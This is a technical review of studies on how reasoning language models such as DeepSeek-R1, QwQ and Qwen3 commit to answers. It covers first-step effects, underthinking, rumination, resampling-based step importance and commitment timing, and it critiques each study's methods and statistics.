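On its hardest group of problems, the distilled 7B model answered 56.7% correctly when its first step was right and 14.0% when it was wrong, a gap of about 43 points. If, hypothetically, 80% of the model's own first steps were wrong, its overall accuracy would be about 22.5%, and planting a wrong first step would lower that by only 8.5 points. A small drop from planted errors is therefore compatible with a large gap between right and wrong first steps.

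An unfinished opening also contains no answer for the model to copy, whereas the altered solutions contained everything except a correct last line. Most of the models had to continue a trace that a different model had begun, which *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) treats as a separate ability. Some openings may have contained no error, since the grid problem was one of the items.

Another item, a geometry problem, comes closer to a misreading. Point E lies on the line through C and D, with D between E and C and E two units from D, so EC = CD + 2. The opening copies the condition correctly and even describes going two units beyond D, but then gives EC = CD − 2. As in some of the altered puzzles, the model states the condition but does not use it. LaBoR does not distinguish errors like this from calculation slips, so its scores can't show whether they are harder for models to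 correct. An October 2025 revision of the paper omits the benchmark.

### Choosing among openings

If the beginning of a trace indicates how it will end, a program could abandon bad traces early and save the cost of finishing them. Liao and colleagues call this early pruning. People often run a model many times on one problem and take the most common answer, which improves accuracy but is expensive. Early pruning works as follows:

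1. The model writes 64 openings to the same problem, each 512 tokens long.
2. A second model, which Alibaba trained to judge partial solutions to mathematics problems, scores every opening.
3. The program keeps the 16 with the highest scores, and the reasoning model finishes those.
4. The 16 finished traces vote on the answer.

This gave about the same accuracy as finishing all 64 traces and used between 27% and 29% of the tokens, which is the source of the claimed saving of up to 70%. But most of that saving would be possible without scoring anything. Running the model only 16 times uses 25% as many tokens as running it 64 times and lowers accuracy by about two points. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across two AIME contests, another mathematics contest and a set of graduate-level science questions.

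| Model | 64 full traces | 16 full traces | Best 16 of 64 openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2 | 39.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| Magistral-Small | 79.2 | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.8 |

Scoring alone therefore adds between 0.9 and 3.3 points. The gain is modest, but it is cleaner evidence than the 40-point gap because the scorer compares openings for the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't produce it. Voting probably hides part of the effect, since a vote can be right even when several traces are wrong, and a better scorer might show a larger one. The gain was smaller when the openings were only 256 tokens long. Liao and colleagues suggest that such short openings contain too little reasoning to judge, which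 would fit the idea that a good opening helps because it already contains part of the solution.

*First-Step Advantage*, by Jain, Miller and colleagues, had also changed how models began a problem, but in ordinary small models rather than reasoning models. Seven-billion-parameter models gained up to 24 points on grade-school word problems when a larger model guided them. They could evidently finish many problems that they could not start on their own, though the guidance may include some of the solution.

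### Guesses before any reasoning

A model may also lean towards an answer before it has written anything. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's immediate answer with its answer after full reasoning, and found that the reasoning often ended on the same wrong answer. Here too, the difficulty of the question could explain the match, because a question with a tempting wrong answer may lead the model to it by either route, without the immediate guess influencing the reasoning.

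*The First Impression Problem* (2025) followed such guesses through the trace. The researchers picked 100 runs in which the model's usual immediate answer was 2 but it eventually gave the correct answer, 3. After each sentence of reasoning, they forced the model to answer and recorded the probabilities of 2 and 3. The probability of 2 gradually fell and that of 3 rose. On average, the pull of the first guess was undetectable once the model had spelled out the word that the question was about. Because the researchers chose only runs that ended correctly, this shows that a first guess can fade but not how often it does. They also found that a conflict between the guess and the later reasoning tended to make traces longer, with more reflection than the problem needed.

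### "Okay" and "To"

The first word of a trace can affect its length and accuracy even when the word has nothing to do with the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) studied three of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had learned from the text of both V3, a larger model that usually works straight through a problem, and R1, which doubles back to check itself. The researchers made the distilled models begin with a particular word and let them continue. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" doubled back more, ran longer and did better on mathematics, while those that began with words such as "To" were more direct. Across the openings, accuracy varied by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

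Longer reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On sums in base 7, the models mostly worked straight through by default, and openings such as "Okay" raised their scores by up to 60%. For 66 + 50, which is 146 in base 7, the distilled 8B model added each column correctly but then put the digits together as 116. With "Okay" at the start, it got 146 and confirmed the result by converting the numbers to base 10 and back. On questions about capital cities, the effect was the opposite. Asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5B model answered Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", the model wrote that it remembered Athens was the capital, went back and forth for several paragraphs, and settled on Thessaloniki.

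Nguyen and colleagues think the cause is training examples that show which path a solver took but not why. They tested this by training small models on puzzles made of linked equations, such as m = n + 12. In each puzzle, two chains of equations lead away from a known number, and only one reaches the variable in question. A worked solution that starts from the known number must pick a chain in its first line, and the training solutions gave no reason for the choice. As training continued, the models became highly confident in their choice whether or not it was right. They solved more puzzles on a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed began to fall. Listing the same equations in a different order could change which chain they picked. When the researchers added a line to each training solution explaining the choice, the chance of success over many attempts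 no longer fell.

This is a plausible account of how a model could learn to commit itself in its first few words. The distilled models commit to a style of reasoning, which is closer to a strategy than to a reading, since "Okay" makes no claim about the question. The style does affect how likely the model is to recheck its work. How far this extends to models that learned to reason by other means is uncertain, because "Okay" may work mainly as a label for R1's text in the data DeepSeek used.

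The finding may also help explain why the 40-point gap, which came from a model in this same distilled family, was so much larger than the gap for Qwen3-8B. A trace that works straight through may never contain the word "Alternatively", and some of the openings that Liao and colleagues generated for LaBoR did not. If the main experiment included such traces, their first step was the entire trace, so the first and final answers would agree almost automatically.

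## DeepSeek-R1 after its first pass: switching and repeating

In the experiments on first steps, the opening ended where the model wrote "Alternatively". In early 2025, two groups of researchers examined what R1 and similar open models do after that point, and their findings seem to conflict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, concluded that the models abandon good approaches too quickly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 keeps returning to approaches it has already checked. Wang and colleagues' conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models fix on a first reading.

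### Counting changes of approach

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, tested R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on questions from AIME, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They divided each response into "thoughts", stretches that each follow one approach. To do this, they first read QwQ's responses and listed the expressions that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, to find such expressions in every response and judge whether each marked a real change of approach.

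On average, wrong responses contained 225% more tokens than right ones (3.25 times as many) and changed approach 418% more often (about 5.2 times as often), so the typical stretch between changes was probably about a third shorter. In the ordinary models tested, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

As with the first-step results, difficulty must explain part of this, since Wang and colleagues found that the models changed approach more often on harder problems. But longer responses were also more often wrong when the problem was the same. When they ran R1 four times on each AIME 2024 problem and kept the shortest response, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 81.4%. This doesn't show that length or switching causes the errors, since a model that is stuck will keep trying things.

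### Whether the abandoned ideas were good

A model that switches may be dropping a good idea, or it may never have had one. To tell which, Wang and colleagues gave two of DeepSeek's distilled models the problem, the correct answer and a single thought, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it the top confidence score. By this test, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, and a notable share of the earliest thoughts were correct. They named this dropping of good ideas underthinking.

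They checked the judges on the last thoughts of 90 QwQ responses, where the final answer showed whether the thought was right. The judges recognised 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 wrong ones. They therefore passed 10 of the 55 wrong thoughts, or about 18%. That rate matters a great deal when a response contains many thoughts. If a response has n thoughts, all of them wrong, and the judges err independently on each, the chance that they pass at least one is

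1 − 0.818ⁿ,

which reaches 70% at n = 6. QwQ used switching words about 16 times per AIME response. The judges' mistakes alone could thus produce the 70% figure, although fewer responses would be affected if the mistakes clustered on the same problems. Mistakes of this kind would not obviously cluster at the start of a response, so the early correct thoughts are better evidence. Even there, an opening that only sets up the problem may be easy to accept as promising, particularly for a judge that has seen the answer.

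To measure underthinking, Wang and colleagues took each wrong response and found the token at which its first correct thought ended. With T̂ for that position and T for the length of the whole response, the score is

1 − T̂/T,

averaged over all the wrong responses. If the response contains no correct thought, T̂ equals T and the score is zero. In their example, QwQ's first thought recognises that two equations describe ellipses and sets them equal to look for shared points. It ends at token 411. The response continues to token 7,681, through 25 thoughts in all, and finishes with a guess. Its score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

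The score depends on how much text follows the first accepted thought, not on how often the model switches. QwQ would have scored the same if it had used the other 7,270 tokens on a single calculation that led nowhere. The averages can also rest on very few responses. R1 scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 against QwQ's 65.0%, but R1's average comes from only the eight problems, out of 30, that it got wrong. On the hardest MATH500 problems the order was reversed, with R1 at 65.4% and QwQ at 58.2%.

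### Making the models persist

Wang and colleagues then tried to discourage switching directly. A language model works out each token's probability from a numerical score. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, the researchers subtracted 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively". This makes such a word about 20 times less likely relative to the others (e³ ≈ 20). The results, with accuracy in per cent:

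| Model and questions | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with penalty | Switching words, normal | Switching words, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| Distilled 32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

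Accuracy improved in every row, but the largest gain came where switching fell least. R1's use of switching words fell by well over half, while its accuracy rose by one point, or about ten of 960 attempts, which could be chance. If hasty switching caused most of the errors, we would expect accuracy to rise most where switching fell most. Prompting R1 to finish every idea it started changed little, and accuracy slipped to 72.4%.

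A penalty of this kind also blocks sensible switches. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, therefore built a program that intervenes only when the abandoned idea looks good:

1. The program watches the trace for words such as "alternatively".
2. When one appears, a second model, trained to judge partial solutions, scores the thought that has just ended.
3. If the score is above 0.7, the program deletes the switch and adds a sentence telling the model that the idea is promising and worth pursuing.
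4. The model continues from there. The program does this at most three times per problem.

On AIME 2024, the reported accuracy of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the penalty from Wang and colleagues. The finished version of QwQ-32B rose from 79.5% to 86.7%. But when the threshold was 0.68, 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, QwQ-32B scored 73.3%, which is worse than without the program, and two of the distilled models also fell below their normal scores. All five models did best at exactly 0.70, beating the thresholds on either side by 7 to 23 points, for no obvious reason. Each of these threshold scores is also a whole number of problems out of 30, which an average over the stated 32 runs would seldom give, so they may come from single runs.

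The program's simplest variant intervened at the first three switches regardless of how the judge rated the idea. With this variant, the 1.5B model scored 18.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 20.0% normally, so persistence alone did not help it. Zhang and colleagues also measure underthinking differently, by counting thoughts shorter than a set length, such as 100 tokens. This measure counts a bad idea as underthinking even when the model is right to dismiss it quickly.

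### The stages of an R1 trace

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, mostly the work of researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, describes R1's traces as a sequence of stages:

1. **Problem definition.** R1 restates the problem and usually ends by naming what it has to find.
2. **First long pass.** R1 breaks the problem into parts and works through to an interim answer. The researchers call this the bloom cycle.
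3. **Reconstruction.** R1 goes back over the first pass, questioning an assumption or trying another method. It may do this many times.
4. **Final decision.** R1 declares itself confident and gives its answer.

The researchers had GPT-4o label the stages in 400 traces from four kinds of task, using human-written rules and examples, and inspected the labels themselves. R1 wrote about the same amount of text defining the problem in all four. The tasks differed mainly in how much reconstruction R1 did.

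In one trace, the question is how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half that much white. R1 gets the right answer, three, in its first pass. It then checks whether "half that much" refers to the blue fibre and concludes that it does. It looks for another interpretation, rereads the sentence and finds none. Then it considers whether the phrase could mean half of the total, and rejects that too. The researchers call this rumination, meaning that the model returns to a formulation it has already examined without producing a new one. Here R1 is rechecking its reading of the problem and not just its arithmetic, but it keeps testing the same few words.

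On mathematics problems, R1's first pass was usually its longest cycle. Later cycles got shorter, though a longer one appeared very roughly every five reconstructions on average, most often just after the first pass. In these longer cycles, R1 typically took up a new formulation and followed it to an answer, which the researchers call a re-bloom. In the short ones, it either ruminated or dropped a new idea before finishing it.

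A longer trace concerns eight people at a round table, three of whom, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 first treats the trio as a single block. Six units can sit around a table in 5! = 120 ways, and the trio can sit in 3! = 6 orders, so R1 gets 720, which is correct. It then tries fixing Pierre's seat and gets 2 × 120 = 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the trio. Seating him at each end adds another 240, bringing the total back to 720, but R1 misses these cases. In the thirteenth cycle it is back at 240 and still hasn't settled which figure is correct. In the twentieth, after writing that Rosa and Thomas must sit on either side of Pierre, it gets 480.

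To measure rumination, the researchers calculated the share of repeated five-word sequences in each trace. The share rose with the difficulty of the problem, and there was some sign that it was higher in wrong traces. Long texts repeat themselves more anyway, so this is weak evidence that repetition does harm. In a better test, of trace length, they sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and grouped each problem's traces by length. On many problems accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. They suggest that in the longest traces R1 either pursues a wrong approach until it gives up, or finds the right answer and then wrongly rejects it.

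R1 also ruminates over sentences that need no working out. The researchers gave it sentences like "More girls graduated than John did", which sound natural but make no meaningful comparison, and ordinary versions with "boys" in place of "John". Its traces for the odd sentences were more than 1,000 tokens longer on average. But many of the ordinary ones also took about 1,000 tokens, and a second cluster took about 3,000, with R1 going back and forth between the same answers and sometimes repeating whole phrases.

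Qwen3 showed the same stages as R1, but gpt-oss wrote shorter traces without the repeated reconstruction. R1's habits may come partly from its training examples, some of which DeepSeek filtered and had people correct.

### A guess that prolongs the checking

*The First Impression Problem* suggests that a model may keep checking an answer that is already right partly because the answer differs from its immediate guess. The researchers estimated this guess by having the model answer each question 64 times without reasoning, under several wordings. They then split the questions into halves by how far the guesses were from the model's reasoned answer. They tested R1, QwQ-32B and a distilled 14B model on counting letters, logic puzzles and AIME problems. Traces were between 21% and 43% longer in the half where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. The models took about equally long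 to reach their first answer in both halves, which suggests that the questions were similarly hard and that the extra text was mostly later reflection.

The researchers tested the cause in two ways, both on the 14B model. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the trace reached its first answer. This shortened the text after that point by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets, though by only one problem on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025.

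In the other test, they changed the guess. They trained the model on 50 rewordings of a false statement about one letter-counting question and then asked it that question. Traces averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other words, and accuracy was 83.4% instead of 89.5%. Training on true statements did the opposite, shortening traces from 601 tokens to 412 and raising accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. This is the stronger test because the comparison group went through the same kind of training.

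The guess affects the model differently from the opening lines in the altered-step experiment, where the model often kept a wrong number. Here the model usually reasons to an answer that contradicts the guess, and the guess then makes it doubt that answer. The drop in accuracy after the false statements suggests that this doubt sometimes leads it to give up a correct answer. On letter counting, the researchers tried four methods for shortening traces. All four produced shorter text, but traces were still 27% to 46% longer when the guesses were further away.

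Deleting the question also removes the model's only way to discover that it misread the question. Accuracy hardly fell, so rereading seldom uncovered a misreading in these tests. But a request to count the letters in a word is hard to misread, and the result might be quite different for the altered puzzles or for a vague instruction.

### Before and after the first answer

The two accounts of R1 disagree largely because they describe different parts of the trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, including a later version of R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find each possible answer in a trace. More than 90% of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took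 up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how well the models correct themselves, because it includes passages after right answers, where there is nothing to correct. If a model's first answers are right 70% of the time, it must repair at least 12% of the wrong ones to gain 3.5 points overall. Still, these models mostly repeat themselves once they have an answer, which is consistent with what the Mila researchers found. Kang and colleagues found that on harder problems the first answer comes later and fewer rechecks follow it. Wang and colleagues studied wrong responses to hard problems, so much of the switching they counted probably happened before the model had any answer to confirm.

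The two groups also count changes of approach differently. If a trace goes back and forth between two methods ten times, Wang and colleagues would probably count ten changes, while the Mila researchers would count two formulations and a lot of rumination. The round-table trace is similar, with many switches and few ideas. It is also a case of underthinking, because R1 had the right answer in its first pass.

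### New methods for the same reading

Underthinking, as Wang and colleagues defined it, raises s, the chance of dropping a right start in the earlier calculation of when revision helps. A model that fixes on its first reading has a low s and a low r, the chance of repairing a wrong start, so the two faults are close to opposites. One trace can still have both, because a model can change its strategy while keeping the same reading, as with the dinner bill. QwQ's 25 thoughts about the ellipses moved from algebra to geometry to optimisation, and each of those switches would have been unlikely to reveal a miscopied equation.

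Sometimes a change of method also changes the reading. When R1 fixed Pierre's seat, "sit together" became "sit on either side of Pierre", and R1 went on as though it were still solving the original problem. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) found similar changes in models that reason about images. They cut each trace after every line, forced an answer, and counted the cases where some cut gave the right answer but the full trace ended on a wrong one. On one set of questions, VL-Rethinker was right at some cut 76.7% of the time and right at the end 63.0% of the time, so it lost about 18% of the right answers it had reached. That figure overstates s, because about 17 forced answers per trace give a model many chances to be right by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because the models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%)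 than on multiple-choice ones (11%). In 4,842 traces that lost a right answer, the main causes were faulty logic and a changed interpretation of the picture, while calculation errors caused only a small share.

Other researchers use "underthinking" differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to reasoning that is abnormally short or missing. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) uses it for reasoning models that rely on rules of thumb on hard tasks, and *WordPolo* (2026), a word-guessing test, uses it for shallow, intuitive solutions. Wang and colleagues described models that produce many candidate solutions but do too little work on the promising ones, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this behavior under overthinking.

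The difference matters for choosing a remedy. A model that underthinks in the second sense answers using the first approach it generates, which is much closer to fixing on a first reading. Penalising the word "alternatively" would make that model even less likely to reconsider.

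## Resampling traces to find when an answer is fixed

Trace lengths and switching words give only indirect evidence of when a model settles on an answer. Resampling, or restarting the model many times from one point in its trace, gives more direct evidence. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled thousands of solutions to mathematics problems. Their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that a model usually fixes its answer at the start and then writes a trace to support it.

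### Value and advantage

The method works as follows:

1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers split its trace into steps at the blank lines.
2. They cut the trace just before one step and have the model continue from there 50 times, with the usual randomness.
3. They count how many continuations end in the same answer as the original trace. That share is the value of the text before the cut, which they call the prefix.
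4. They repeat this with the step included. The change in value is the step's advantage:

advantage of a step = value of (prefix + step) − value of prefix.

The terms come from reinforcement learning. A value of 100% means the answer no longer depends on what the model writes next, and a value of 20% means the answer can still change. The researchers can also count correct answers instead of matching ones.

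In one example, a model works on a competition geometry problem. At step 220, it wonders whether it made an error in the problem setup and decides to check again, but the value doesn't change. At step 305, it wonders whether the error is in the coordinates it gave to point A, which turn out to have a wrong sign. The value rises from about 52% to about 94%, or from roughly 26 of the 50 continuations to 47, so the step's advantage is 42 points. Both steps begin with "Alternatively, maybe", and a reader would probably give them equal weight. The second step specifies where the error might be, which may explain the difference, but one pair of steps isn't enough to establish that.

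Fifty continuations give a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way when the true value is 50%, and about 20 points for the difference between two neighbouring estimates. A long trace would therefore contain many apparent jumps that are only noise. To reduce this noise, Du and colleagues assumed that the value stays level between jumps, which let them pool all the estimates on either side of a possible jump. They called a step consequential if it had at least a 95% chance of having moved the value by more than 10 points. When they chose steps using half of the continuations and checked them against the other half, 97% to 99% held up, compared with 10% to 36% when they compared each step only with its neighbour. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 1.8% of steps for the smallest model without thinking and about 0.5% with thinking.

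### How wrong answers became fixed

Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems with thinking turned off. They also tested the smallest model with thinking on, using three of the sets. They called a value high if at least 32 of the 50 continuations reached the answer, and sorted the responses by how the value changed. In a sudden climb, a single step accounts for at least half of the rise, and in a gradual climb no step does. These are the main paths to a wrong answer, as percentages of the wrong responses:

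| Path of the value | Thinking off, three models | Thinking on, smallest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High from the first step to the last | 1–3 | 12.4 |
| Gradual climb | 39–46 | 59 |
| Sudden climb | 48–56 | 24 |

If a model's opening lines usually decided the answer, we would expect that answer to be likely from the start or to become likely in one jump near the beginning. The thinking model's wrong answers mostly became likely gradually, so different continuations could still have reached another answer well into the trace. The sudden jumps are less informative because the categories don't record where in the trace they happened. Many probably happened late, since the most common consequential steps in wrong responses were those that state the final answer, and Du and colleagues suspect that the models without thinking often make up an answer at the very end.

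The 59% may be somewhat too high. Traces with thinking have hundreds of steps and traces without it have dozens, so a single change of answer in a thinking trace is more likely to be spread over several steps and count as gradual. The 12.4% may also be too high. Du and colleagues removed traces of more than 600 steps to save computing, which left 81% of them, and the longest traces may include many in which the model switched repeatedly between answers. These results come from one small thinking model on problems with a single intended reading.

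### What a high value at the first step means

Thinking helped mainly by producing more responses whose value, now counting correct answers, was high from the first step to the last. Their share rose from 24% to 61%, mostly at the expense of responses whose value was never high. The removal of long traces can't account for this rise, because the share would still be about 49% even if none of the removed traces had belonged in the group. Larger models showed a smaller gain, from 25% to 39%. Du and colleagues conclude that with thinking, more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

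That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The value at the first step comes from 50 fresh attempts at the problem, each with its own full reasoning, so it is the model's accuracy on that problem. A high value shows that the model reliably solves the problem by reasoning, not that it had the answer beforehand. It doesn't show that the reasoning is free of mistakes either, because the value would stay high throughout if the model always made the same early mistake and always caught it.

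In the same way, a wrong answer is fixed from the start if the model gives it in most fresh attempts. Qwen3-8B's advice to walk to the car wash, which Jo got in nearly every run, would be an example. Contest problems seldom have one wrong answer that most attempts give, so the rates of 1% to 12% probably understate how often this would happen on questions with an obvious misreading.

Advantage also misses a reading that the model adopts nearly every time. Suppose that a model's first step contains a wrong reading in 95 of 100 attempts, and that it ends on a particular wrong answer 90% of the time after that reading and 10% of the time otherwise. (The numbers are invented.) The value before the first step is

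0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

and after the wrong reading it is 0.90. The step has an advantage of only 4 points, too little to count as consequential, even though the other reading would have cut the chance of the wrong answer by 80 points. Du and colleagues derive a formula that recovers the larger figure. If π is the chance that the model writes the step anyway, then

effect of writing this step instead of another = advantage ÷ (1 − π),

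which here is 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. They didn't measure this quantity, because it requires deciding when two differently worded steps say the same thing. A reading that nearly every attempt shares is therefore hard to detect with their method, except through a value that is high from the start.

In another experiment, a single sentence in the prompt had this effect. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7B model, with thinking on, 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, chosen because other readers strongly agreed that they had. In a second version, they added a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The share of responses that cleared the poster rose from 37% to 95%, while the share with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The traces were about as long in both versions. In the printed example, the model goes back and forth over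 the poster's conduct while the value stays close to 100%. The reasoning had almost no part in the outcome, though deferring to an expert on a moral question isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Sentences that carry the most weight

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had earlier used resampling in *Thought Anchors* to find which sentences most affect the final answer. They ran 100 continuations from just before each sentence and kept those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They compared the final answers with those of 100 continuations that included the original sentence, and rated a sentence as more important the more these differed. Sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt, including those in which it backtracked, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

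The main example is the problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four. Counting four binary digits for every 6 gives the wrong answer, 20.

1. The model starts towards 20, and over sentences 6 to 12 its chance of finishing correctly falls steadily.
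2. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer rises sharply.
3. It gets 419,430, works out that this needs 19 binary digits, and notices the conflict with 20.
4. It rechecks both conversions and, in sentence 66, explains that leading zeros don't count.

The model leaves a wrong start here by changing its strategy. Its reading of the question was right all along.

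Bogdan and colleagues also tried forcing an answer at each sentence, as Liao and colleagues did after the first step. This made calculations look most important and missed sentence 13, because the model had chosen a method there but had not yet worked out the answer. Forcing answers therefore tends to place the turning point too late, at the calculation instead of the decision that led to it.

The study covers 20 traces from one 14B model distilled from R1, on ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Because the problems were chosen to have uncertain outcomes, the traces can't show how often an answer is fixed from the start. Du and colleagues, who used a much larger sample, agree only in part. In correct answers written with thinking on, they found that expressions of doubt were among the steps most often consequential, but so were calculations.

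These steps are hard to identify by reading the trace, since a sentence that starts with "wait" may or may not change the outcome. Du and colleagues trained language models on the resampling results, then had them rank the steps by importance in new solutions written without thinking. Of the top 0.5% of steps in wrong responses, 55% to 60% were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in right responses.

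### Forced answers and sudden commitment

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and found that the answer usually appears abruptly. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and recorded the model's confidence in each forced answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH500, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for gemma and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss. After it, the models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work, but their confidence never fell back below the halfway mark.

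These findings seem to contradict the gradual climbs partly because the two studies looked at different traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was right without any reasoning, or in which the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. The remaining traces almost all ended correctly, while the gradual climbs were towards wrong answers. Forcing an answer partway through also favours sudden changes. In a calculation, a forced answer can't be right until the last few lines, whereas resampling also counts how the earlier steps make those lines likely.

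They also altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces, shifting each by up to 5. The final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before it. In the second case, though, they had also cut off the rest of the trace, so the model had no later text to recover from, and the gap between the two figures overstates the effect of where the numbers were altered.

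The timing also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, both far larger than the models in the other studies. Besides forcing answers, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before another language model could predict it from the trace's text. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, predictions started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

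On MMLU-Redux, the final answer was readable much earlier in the full R1 than in its smallest distilled version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A large model may therefore settle early because it knows the answer, which isn't premature. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking occurs almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. This is compatible with the idle rechecking that Scalena and colleagues saw, because a response can contain a real change of answer followed by a long stretch of checking.

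Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give the most exact definition, for yes-or-no questions only. At each token they compute the probability that the model would now write "yes" and the probability that it would write "no", and take the difference of their logarithms:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

The model has committed at the first token where the answer it eventually gives is the more likely one, |δ| is at least 2 (a probability of about 88%), and that answer stays more likely until it appears in the text. The lead time is the number of tokens between commitment and the answer's appearance.

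One experiment tested a 4B Qwen3 model without extended reasoning. When the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, and give its verdict in the last of five lines, it committed to an answer about 17 tokens before the verdict appeared, or roughly 26 tokens into the response. When it had to say whether one sum was larger than another, it committed an average of 31 tokens before the verdict, only about five tokens into the response. That is early enough to suggest a guess, and it was right 84% of the time. Eight of the wrong responses also met the definition of commitment, but with a lead of 19 tokens, so the model settled on its wrong answers later than on its right ones. Eight responses to a simple task are little evidence, but they fit the finding that few wrong answers are fixed from the start.

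### Wrong answers that waver and wrong options that lead

Zhang and colleagues also note that resampling can mislead under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token. Restarting from any point in the original text then reproduces the rest of it, so the answer looks fixed everywhere, even if the model could have reached other answers. Du and colleagues avoided this by sampling with ordinary randomness.

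In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut greedy traces from seven open models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had the model finish once from each cut. On AIME problems that the models solved, the answers quickly settled on the right one, but on problems that the models got wrong, the answers kept changing, often between several wrong ones. This counts against early fixation, since a model fixed on its first answer should return to it from every cut. But the main comparison used greedy continuations, which should have repeated the original answer. The changes probably came from reformatting the unfinished traces, so some of them may reflect the interruption itself.

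In some traces, the model reached the right answer from many of the cuts, but the original run ended on a wrong one. Taking the most common answer across the cuts raised accuracy by up to 13 points, or about four of the 30 AIME problems set in a year. The first answers in these traces were better than the last, so the fault was closer to underthinking than to anchoring.

The highest rate of premature commitment comes from a model that reasons about images. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly after writing out its reasoning. They measured the probability of each option at the start of the trace, at each quarter, and at the end. They counted an error as prematurely committed if the wrong option led by the halfway point and kept its lead at every later check, and found this in 33.8% of errors.

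A wrong option counts if it is ahead by any margin. The right option's average probability fell from 28.5% at the start to 26.6% a quarter of the way through, while the wrong option's rose from 26.8% to 28.5%. With gaps of about two points, the answer is far from settled, and the model might have chosen either option if Pan and colleagues had resampled it.

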